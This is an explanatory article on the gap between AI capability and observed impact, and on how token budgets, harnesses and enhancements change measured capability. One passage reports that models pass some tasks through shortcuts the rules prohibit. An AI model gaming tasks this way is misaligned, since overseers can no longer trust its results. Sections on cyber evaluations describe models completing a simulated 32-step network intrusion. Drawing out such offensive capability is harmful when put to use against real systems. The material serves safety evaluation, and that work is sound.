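# Slow AI deployment and the gap between what models can do and their observed impact

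## What a quiet record of AI impact could mean

Slow AI deployment is the delay between when an AI model becomes able to do some kind of work and when people use it for that work widely enough to have an effect. The delay puzzles economists because a technology that can do skilled work should raise output per worker. It also makes a model's record harder for safety researchers to interpret. If few people have yet trusted the model with anything important, a short list of accidents is weak evidence of what it could do.

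By 2026, AI could do much more than its observed effect on the US economy suggested. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) cite the apparent resolution of the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as a sign that AI already speeds up research. Yet they find that AI has so far had small effects on aggregate productivity growth and small, somewhat mixed effects on jobs. Productivity growth did pick up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to factors that predate generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). They also report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

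Some economic effects of AI are already visible, though. Building data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs, and Carollo and colleagues think the price effects, which extend to software, were large enough to lift headline inflation. One figure also suggests that AI may be raising productivity. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker in publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing grew by 13.70% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17% in the whole economy. But growth in that sector has averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so the unusual part is about six percentage points, over a single year, in a sector with 1.8% of US employment.

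Recorded harms have also increased. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Both totals are very low given that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026). They describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

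### From the model to the record

Six things have to happen before a model's ability shows up in a statistic or an incident database, and the record stays quiet if any of them falls short.

1. The model can do the task. Capability means what a model can do on a stated kind of task, with stated tools and a stated budget, so a model may have the capability with a web browser and an hour of computing and lack it without them.
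2. Somebody gets the model to show it. This work is elicitation, and it includes writing better prompts, adding tools, allowing longer runs and training the model further.
3. A company offers the ability in a product.
4. People take the product up, for more than the odd question.
5. Their use changes something: a firm finishes its accounts sooner, or a fraud succeeds that would have failed.
6. Somebody records the change in a form that others can count.

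A good deal of elicitation goes into the harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A test score therefore reflects both the model and its harness, but people disagree about how much the harness adds. In the discussion of *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* on the forum LessWrong, one participant said that commercial coding tools perform much better mainly because of their scaffolding. Another replied with scores for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The model scored 67% with a minimal harness whose only tool was a command line. The participant compared this with a score of 74% but didn't describe the setup behind the higher figure. The seven-point difference is modest, but it comes from a single test on which developers had already worked hard.

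In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that presents AI as "normal technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four parts of the path from new methods to social impact. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises. For a disruptive technology, diffusion may require firms to reorganise and societies to change their norms and laws.

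The stages are separated because they run at different speeds. A company can release a new model to everyone in a day, but its customers will still need time to change how they work, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also hold that benefits and risks come primarily from deployment, not from development. On that view, a better model should by itself have little effect on the record. Their four terms leave out elicitation and record-keeping, but both matter for interpreting a quiet record, because testers may fail to elicit an ability the model has, and an effect may happen without being recorded.

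### Four explanations, and what each predicts

The models may be weaker than their test scores suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which reportedly scored among the top 10% of bar exam candidates. The exam relies heavily on knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, but requires little of the judgement needed for a legal filing. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was partly inferring the disease from its treatment.

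Neither case settles much about the models of late 2026. The sepsis tool was not a language model, and a model cannot solve an open problem in mathematics by recalling the answer. Still, the tasks that are easiest to score are often the least like professional work. If AI has had little impact because the models are weak, wider use will disappoint: the gain from each use will stay small, and firms will keep AI on simple tasks or give it up. Harms that require great skill from the model will stay rare, but accidents from unreliable output will become more common as use grows.

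Another possible explanation is that the models are strong but people use them little. A survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it infrequently, and total use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. At that level of use, even a very good technology could leave national statistics almost unchanged. If this explanation is right, effects should grow as use grows, even if nobody releases another model, and they should appear first among the heaviest users. The information-sector figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Harms should follow the same pattern, including kinds that nobody has seen because nobody has yet given a model the access or instructions that would produce them.

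Working safeguards could also explain why few harms have been recorded. They could hardly explain flat productivity, unless they were so strict that they also blocked useful work. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The absence of an attack does not show that these safeguards prevented one. If safeguards do work, benefits should rise with use while harm per use stays flat or falls. Harm should be more common where safeguards are missing, for instance around models whose weights anyone can download and alter. A model without safeguards should also have a visibly worse record of harm than an equally capable model with them.

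The remaining possibility is that the effects are happening but going unrecorded. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of each case in the AI Incident Database, warns that the sample is biased because reporting is voluntary. It also rates incidents one at a time, so it cannot capture a harm that builds up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. In September 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus relayed a report by the news site Axios that there had been at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, which act on computer systems with some independence. His article, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), adds that most had caused no known real-world harm. The AI Incident Database has 362 entries for all of 2025. The two counts cover different periods and probably apply different thresholds, but the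 difference is large enough that many events could be going unrecorded.

Something similar may be true of the economy. Firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but the effects are not clear in aggregate data. This is weak evidence, because executives have reasons to make their own investments look good. If missing records are the explanation, effects will appear in close studies of firms and company logs well before they appear in official statistics. Counts will also jump whenever reporting improves, even with no change in what the models are doing.

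Some of these predictions overlap. A flat harm record during rapid growth in use is equally consistent with weak models and good safeguards. Analysts need economic data to tell the two apart, because weak models should also limit productivity gains. Rising harm counts could reflect heavier use or better reporting, so analysts need to compare periods with the same reporting rules. The cleanest test would hold the model fixed while use spreads, but this is seldom possible because developers release new models while people are still learning to use the old ones. Different explanations may also apply to different kinds of work. For example, slow adoption might limit a model's impact in programming, where it is reliable, while the same model might be too unreliable for most firms to use in legal work.

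### Capability overhang

The second explanation, that models are strong but little used, is usually called capability overhang, meaning the gap between what available AI can do and what people do with it. Part of that gap is latent capability, which consists of things an existing model can do that no one has yet discovered through testing or use, or that few people use.

"Overhang" earlier referred to hardware in AI forecasting. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) used the phrase for a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is written. Many other powerful systems would then quickly follow the first. In the alternative, the software comes first, while the hardware is still expensive, and powerful systems stay rare for a while.

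LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes algorithms that suddenly make far better use of existing machines. It cites a benchmark production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware improved the speed by a factor of roughly 1,000, and algorithms improved it by a further factor of 43,000. Specialists never agreed on what "compute overhang" means. The short post *Taboo "compute overhang"* found several definitions in use and advised people to drop the term or define it every time.

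Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was using the word for the abilities of language models by November 2022. In *Import AI 310*, Clark (2022) responded to a list of 137 "emergent" abilities, which are poor in smaller models and improve abruptly in larger ones. They ranged from arithmetic to unscrambling words, and people knew about them only because somebody had built a test for each. Clark concluded that models were far more capable than anyone thought, and asked what abilities nobody had thought to test for. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2023), he makes the same point about GPT-4 and adds that people can't know the full range of a model's misuses without knowing the extent of its abilities.

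Later speakers located the gap in how people use models rather than in how models are tested. Osborne (2026), writing for OpenAI in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, describes a gap between people who take advantage of AI and everyone else, and reports that typical power users use about seven times as much of its advanced "thinking capabilities" as typical users. Kevin Scott of Microsoft uses the term to mean that today's models can do more than people use them for. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, prefers "model overhang", which The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* applies to abilities that people will unlock later through new prompts, fine-tuning or better-chosen uses. The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) attributes the shortfall to businesses, schools and regulators that have neither the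 safeguards nor the plans to use what exists. The diagnosis may be correct, but it is convenient for OpenAI and Microsoft, which sell these products, because it places the problem with their customers.

A hypothetical example shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose that a model can do 60% of the tasks in an economy, that 30% of firms use it, and that those firms use it for 20% of the tasks it can do. If firms are alike in size and in the work they do, the model is used for 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.036, or 3.6% of all work. If 60% of firms later use the same model for 50% of the tasks it can do, that share rises fivefold to 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.18, or 18% of all work.

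A much weaker model can produce the same starting figure. Suppose it can do only 12% of tasks, and the same 30% of firms use it for every one of them. It would also affect 3.6% of work (0.12 × 0.30 × 1). If every firm adopted it, that share would rise to at most 12%, while the stronger model could in principle reach 60%. An observer can't tell from the 3.6% alone which model is in use, and has to measure ability and use separately.

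Some people think slow deployment helps safety because it gives developers and institutions time to find faults and adapt while the stakes are still fairly low. Others think it does harm because a record of little harm makes people more confident in models whose most dangerous abilities few have yet tried to use.

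## Measuring what an existing model can do

Testers usually measure a model's ability separately from its use by giving it a set of tasks and reporting the percentage it solves. That percentage depends on the model and its harness, but also on how long the testers let the model work and how many tries they allow. Most of these choices make a model look weaker than it is, though some make it look stronger.

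### Running the test

Testers can separate the limits of the model from the limits of their own set-up by working through five steps.

1. Choose tasks that resemble the work of interest and have results that someone can check. Some should take a skilled person many hours, because a model that solves every task has shown only that the test was too easy.
2. Choose a harness, preferably after trying several on a small practice set.
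3. Run the model with rising token budgets. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the budget caps how many it may use on one task. Each task needs several runs, because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.
4. Plot the success rate against the budget, on a scale where equal distances stand for equal multiples.
5. Check whether the curve is still rising at the largest budget.

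Testers don't need separate runs for every budget. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let each run continue towards a large cap and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it reached its best score. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, their curve is

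S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

where N is the number of runs, sᵢ is 1 if run i ever succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the model had used when it succeeded. The last term equals 1 if that happened within the budget t, and 0 otherwise. S(t) is therefore the share of runs that had succeeded by the time they had used t tokens.

This saves a lot of money, but it assumes that the model doesn't plan around its budget. In a July review of capability metrics, METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI models, notes that a worker who expects to have a week will choose a different strategy from one who expects a day. Nobody knows how large this effect is for models.

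A model's measured success rate can't fall as the token budget grows, because a success within 1 million tokens still counts at 10 million. Suppose the rate is 40% at 1 million tokens and 50% at 10 million, where the testers stop. The 50% is correct for that budget, but it is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because some of the failed runs probably needed more tokens.

To decide whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate y at the cap with the rate at half the cap:

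g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below one point counts as a plateau. If a model solves 60% of tasks by 5 million tokens and 63% by 10 million, g is 3/log₁₀(2), or about ten points, and the testers have stopped too early. When the curve flattens at a fairly low token budget, METR considers a single score good enough for most purposes.

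### What larger budgets reveal

McFadyen and colleagues ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added existing AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models, although only two models were tested on all seven. Each model had five runs at each task, and five more in the main experiment. In one set of five the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. When the record of its work grew too long, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary.

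The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the top of the typical range for published tests to this study's cap. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Typical top budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
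| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

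McFadyen and colleagues found little left to gain on the two software benchmarks, while AISI's own summary of the work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. The findings differ because the gains were measured from different starting budgets. Published limits correspond to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench, and between 0.5 million and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the top of each range, after most of the improvement had already happened. A tester who uses a limit at the bottom of the range would miss most of that improvement.

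The small gain on TerminalBench is also misleading by itself, because going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens is only about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a log scale. All six models were still improving at the cap, and scores rose more per tenfold increase in tokens on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam. SWE-Bench Pro is the software test on which scores do seem to be levelling off, at least with this harness.

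A larger token budget barely improved scores on HealthBench, where all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds. In these tests, a model writes medical advice without tools or a patient's reaction. McFadyen and colleagues don't rule out other causes, including an unsuitable harness or an automated grader that can't distinguish good answers from better ones.

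Cybersecurity shows the opposite pattern. All ten models that AISI tested on a set of short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the exercises, or roughly six, were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier study with the security company Irregular, in which recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Success rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which works out to a little over five points per doubling.

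These curves can't rise forever, and people disagree about where they level off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a plateau past some number of tokens for models of every release period, although the largest useful budget has grown over time. This is compatible with AISI's position if AISI's caps lie below the plateau for the newest models on hacking tasks. Testers still have to find the plateau for each generation, since a budget that was large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

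### Long tasks run out of budget first

For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any tested model used to solve the task. Token use rose as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponent implies, so they are rough orders of magnitude at best.

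A single cap of 2.5 million tokens is therefore ample for a ten-minute task but may stop the model before it can finish a ten-hour one, even if it makes no mistakes. Failures then concentrate among the longest tasks, as they would if the model were incapable of long work, so a tester who sees only the final scores can't tell whether the cap or the model's ability caused them.

No model completed AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" on a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions. The range is a simulated corporate network with no active defenders, where the model has to carry out a 32-step attack that ends with stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, revised from 14 in the original study. In that study, raising the budget from 10 million to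 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the best run completed 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

Large token budgets are cheaper than they might seem. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run on a hacking exercise cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, and token prices have been falling. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost starts high because few short runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget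 with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a business but less suitable for a safety test, because an attacker after one valuable target may be willing to pay much more per success.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising token use: models now take on longer tasks, and they may also use more tokens for each hour's worth of human work. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to the person it would replace.

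### Fitting a time horizon

A time horizon summarizes a model's results on many tasks as one length of time. METR's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually much less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes a geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. It chooses a harness on a small practice set and launches six runs at each task in a larger one. It then checks whether the model had enough tokens. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which can be written as

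p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With h at eight hours and β at 1, the 80% horizon is 8 × 0.25, or two hours. If β is 0.5, it shrinks to half an hour. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in how far a user could rely on them.

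When a run ends early, the horizon has to refer to a stated budget. AISI fits its curves to "token-censored" success rates, which count only successes within the chosen budget. A run that solves its task after 20 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 2.5 million and a success at 50 million. AISI can then fit a horizon for each budget from the same runs, without guessing what an unfinished run would have done.

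On AISI's hacking exercises, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the 80% horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, the horizon's upward trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low cap lowers their results the most and makes progress look slower.

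The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI described its suite earlier in 2026, the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so no task was long enough to confirm a 14-hour horizon. AISI had kept the 2.5-million cap partly because, without it, models solved too many tasks for it to calculate a horizon. Experts also estimated most of the human completion times, and just over a third of the tasks had timed attempts.

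METR's horizons have similar weaknesses. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the choice of tasks alone often makes its estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The fitted curve can also give a model a lower horizon when its results improve. METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks. AISI's fits include a penalty term, which limits extreme curves but can also shift the estimated horizon. METR had used one by mistake, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

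The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a more flexible curve. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the AIs than 2-minute tasks. Increasing task length from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

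Testers could avoid expensive runs if they could predict the upper part of the curve from the lower part. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues made some progress on this in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* by modelling each task separately. From 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, they could distinguish successive generations of models. But they could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which safety testers usually need to know.

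### How much the harness changes

Controlled evidence is scarcer for harnesses than for budgets. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses across five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question.

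The simplest harness let the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. The second made it write a full plan before using any tools. The third gave it three roles, in which it planned the work, carried it out and rated its own progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simplest harness and 84% with the three roles. These scores exclude runs disrupted by a software fault at the provider, which affected the more elaborate harnesses most. Counting those runs as wrong answers narrows the gap from 28 points to 14.

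Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on the harness did not hold reliably. It held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the most capable of the three gained as much as the weakest. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a gap of only about six points on the harder questions.

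The study has two limits that affect the 28-point result. The simplest harness had a different web tool and no text editor, so some of the 28 points may come from the tools rather than from how the harness organised the work. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and a model that reasons at length before acting might need less planning from the harness.

Better-known harnesses don't necessarily get better results. METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, with its own much plainer harnesses. Neither tool gave a longer time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. A sensible tester tries at least two harnesses of different designs, and treats a large gap between their results as a sign that a third might get better results still.

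### Scores that are too high

A model can score well because it saw the answers in training. GAIA's validation answers are public, as are those to the FrontierMath problems that AISI used. Evaluators can check for this by scoring the model again on private tasks alone. When METR did so, the 50% horizon moved by 5–10% for most models but fell from about 12 hours to just over seven for Claude Opus 4.6. METR doubts that leaked answers explain the drop, because almost all of it came from a few public tasks in AI research, Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and the model was good at similar work elsewhere. The suite has so few long tasks that a handful of real successes can move the result by hours.

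Models pass some tasks by taking shortcuts that the rules prohibit, and the way these passes are scored can greatly change a measurement. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours when it counted such passes as failures and above 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

A model's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰), a figure testers call pass@10. This figure is useful when the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run the model ten times and keep the version that works, but a patient who receives ten different pieces of medical advice has no such way to choose. Attackers are in the programmer's position, because they learn at once whether an attack has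 succeeded.

AISI's curves tend to show the higher figure, because AISI counts a run as a success if any of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer again added 25 points with feedback on whether its answer was right, but only nine without it. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. If AISI had scored only the first or last answer, most of its success rates would have been lower. Its results can therefore overstate what an ordinary user would get from a model, though they can also understate what the model could do with a better harness.

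Results also depend on how testers divide a token budget between attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total number of tokens across ten short runs instead of one long run, the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose by only three points, and the three newest models in the comparison did worse. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that, with a total of 100 million tokens, three sessions on a shape-packing problem outperformed both one long session and ten short ones. The advantage over the long session was 264 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 82% of direct comparisons.

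### What a capability statement must contain

AISI offers a good example of how to report a time horizon along with its conditions. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task in AISI's set-up, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in its suite. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours on cyber tasks. But it used a 50% success rate, 2 million tokens and a different set of tasks, so the two figures differ in much more than the models tested.

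A usable statement of what a model can do includes the exact model version, the kind of task, the harness and tools, and the token budget. It gives the success rate with a margin of error, the number of attempts the model had, and whether it received feedback on which were correct. It should also say whether success was still rising at the largest budget, since otherwise a reader can't tell whether the result is the model's limit or only a lower bound, and describe what the testers did about leaked answers and prohibited shortcuts. For high-stakes uses, an average success rate may not be enough because, as METR points out, the last five points before perfect reliability can be worth much more than five points gained by a model that fails more than half the time.

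Most published results fall short of this. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported scores on their five main benchmarks, including developers' own announcements and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not report the token budget and 34 did not report the number of runs per task.

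## Allowing for what a released model will be found to do later

A test score reflects the tools and prompts that the testers had at the time. After release, people spend months or years finding better prompts, connecting new tools and building better harnesses. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release therefore has to allow for abilities that people will discover later. Past improvements are the best guide to how much to allow, though the measurements are few and some are old.

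### Five ways to improve a finished model

A post-training enhancement is anything that makes a model perform better after its main training, without repeating that training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted the enhancements of the time into five kinds:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something outside itself, such as a web browser or a calculator.
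- Prompting enhancements change the text that the model receives, for instance by adding a few solved examples.
- Scaffolding enhancements are programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it.
- Solution-choice enhancements produce several answers and pick one to submit.
- Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning, which is a short further round of training.

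A gain of five points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than five points on a reading test. To compare such gains, Davidson and colleagues converted each one into training computation. Suppose a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need computation C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

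The conversion is easy when scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training computation. If a tenfold increase in computation adds *a* points and the enhancement adds *b* points, the enhancement is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^(*b*/*a*). For example, if ten times the computation adds 10 points on a benchmark and a harness adds 7, the harness is equivalent to multiplying training computation by 10^0.7, or about 5. This factor also depends on the benchmark. If ten times the computation adds 20 points on another benchmark, the same 7-point gain is equivalent to a factor of only 10^0.35, or about 2.2.

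Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they could often give only a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, is a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date-related questions, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computation. The tools therefore helped on those questions as much as increasing training computation by a factor of more than 20. The table gives one example of each kind.

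| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training computation) | Computation per run (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on three types of question | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches over possible solutions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
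| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the gains in the survey exceeded 5 and many exceeded 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The low cost matters for safety because far more people can afford to improve a model than to train one. Some enhancements make each run much more expensive, but that does little to deter someone who needs the model to succeed only once.

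These figures probably overstate what a typical enhancement does for a typical task. They come largely from papers that introduced a new technique, and researchers seldom publish techniques that failed. Gains can also vary widely between tasks. The fine-tuning behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, was worth a factor of over 3,900 at following instructions and nothing on many other language benchmarks.

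Nobody knows how well enhancements combine, either. Multiplying two fivefold gains to get a 25-fold gain assumes that each enhancement still adds as many points when the other is present. Sometimes a combination does very well. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of over 67-fold on mathematics benchmarks, and over 2,000-fold on two of them when the model also answered many times and submitted its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much many enhancements together could add, and how the gains change as models grow.

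### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

In 2024, METR measured how much OpenAI's work after the main training had improved GPT-4, and how much more an outside team could improve it. METR used 195 fairly easy tasks for agents, such as repairing a server or building a small website. With a very simple harness, the raw model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. That gain was about as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 when both used METR's best harness.

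METR then tried to improve the released model's results by giving it more tools and training a second model, on nearly 9,000 human ratings, to choose among eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent with the same model, so extra software can also reduce performance.

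METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily make a well-tuned model much more capable. It still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it had tried only a limited set of techniques and lacked full access to the model. Testers who examine a model before its developer has finished tuning it should allow for a large rise in capability, whereas testers of the finished product may have seen most of what an outside team could get from it in a few weeks.

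That second inference holds up poorly for recent models. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while AISI found recent models still improving at 50 million tokens on hacking exercises. In Starace's comparison, changing only the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by at least 14 points. A finished model can now have much more undiscovered capability than GPT-4 seemed to have.

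People looking for undiscovered abilities in a released model can also get help from stronger models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write harnesses for weaker ones. The tasks were questions about what people in a scene know, believe or want. Each strong model could practise on 195 questions with answers, and the researchers then tested its harness on 3,900. The best harness raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 49% to 91% without changing the model.

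Most of the improvement came from the harnesses taking over work from the model. They recognised the type of question, moved unreliable steps into ordinary code and enforced the answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, the builders found rules that could exploit the structure of the questions, so part of the gain came from the test being easy. A harness written for four question sets may also be useless elsewhere, so the 42-point gain is not an estimate of the gain on other tasks.

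Even so, GPT-5.4-mini improved in the experiment because a stronger model wrote software for it, with little human labour, whereas METR's 2024 team had to think of every improvement itself. A released model's abilities in practice can therefore rise whenever a better model comes out that can write software for it, even if its developer never changes it again.

### The unit distance proof

When a new model does something remarkable, older models may have been able to do it too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI said that the model was general-purpose,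 had no scaffold for searching through proofs, and found the result while being tested on a collection of Erdős problems.

The mathematician Xiao Ma then got the same result from GPT-5.5 Pro, which anyone could already pay to use. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers publicized Ma's work, and that OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the new model shifts the curve and makes such discoveries easier. Brown thereby largely concedes that GPT-5.5 Pro was also capable of the discovery. A model that needs coaxing to find a proof costs more to use and is less reliable than one that finds it readily, but it can still find the proof.

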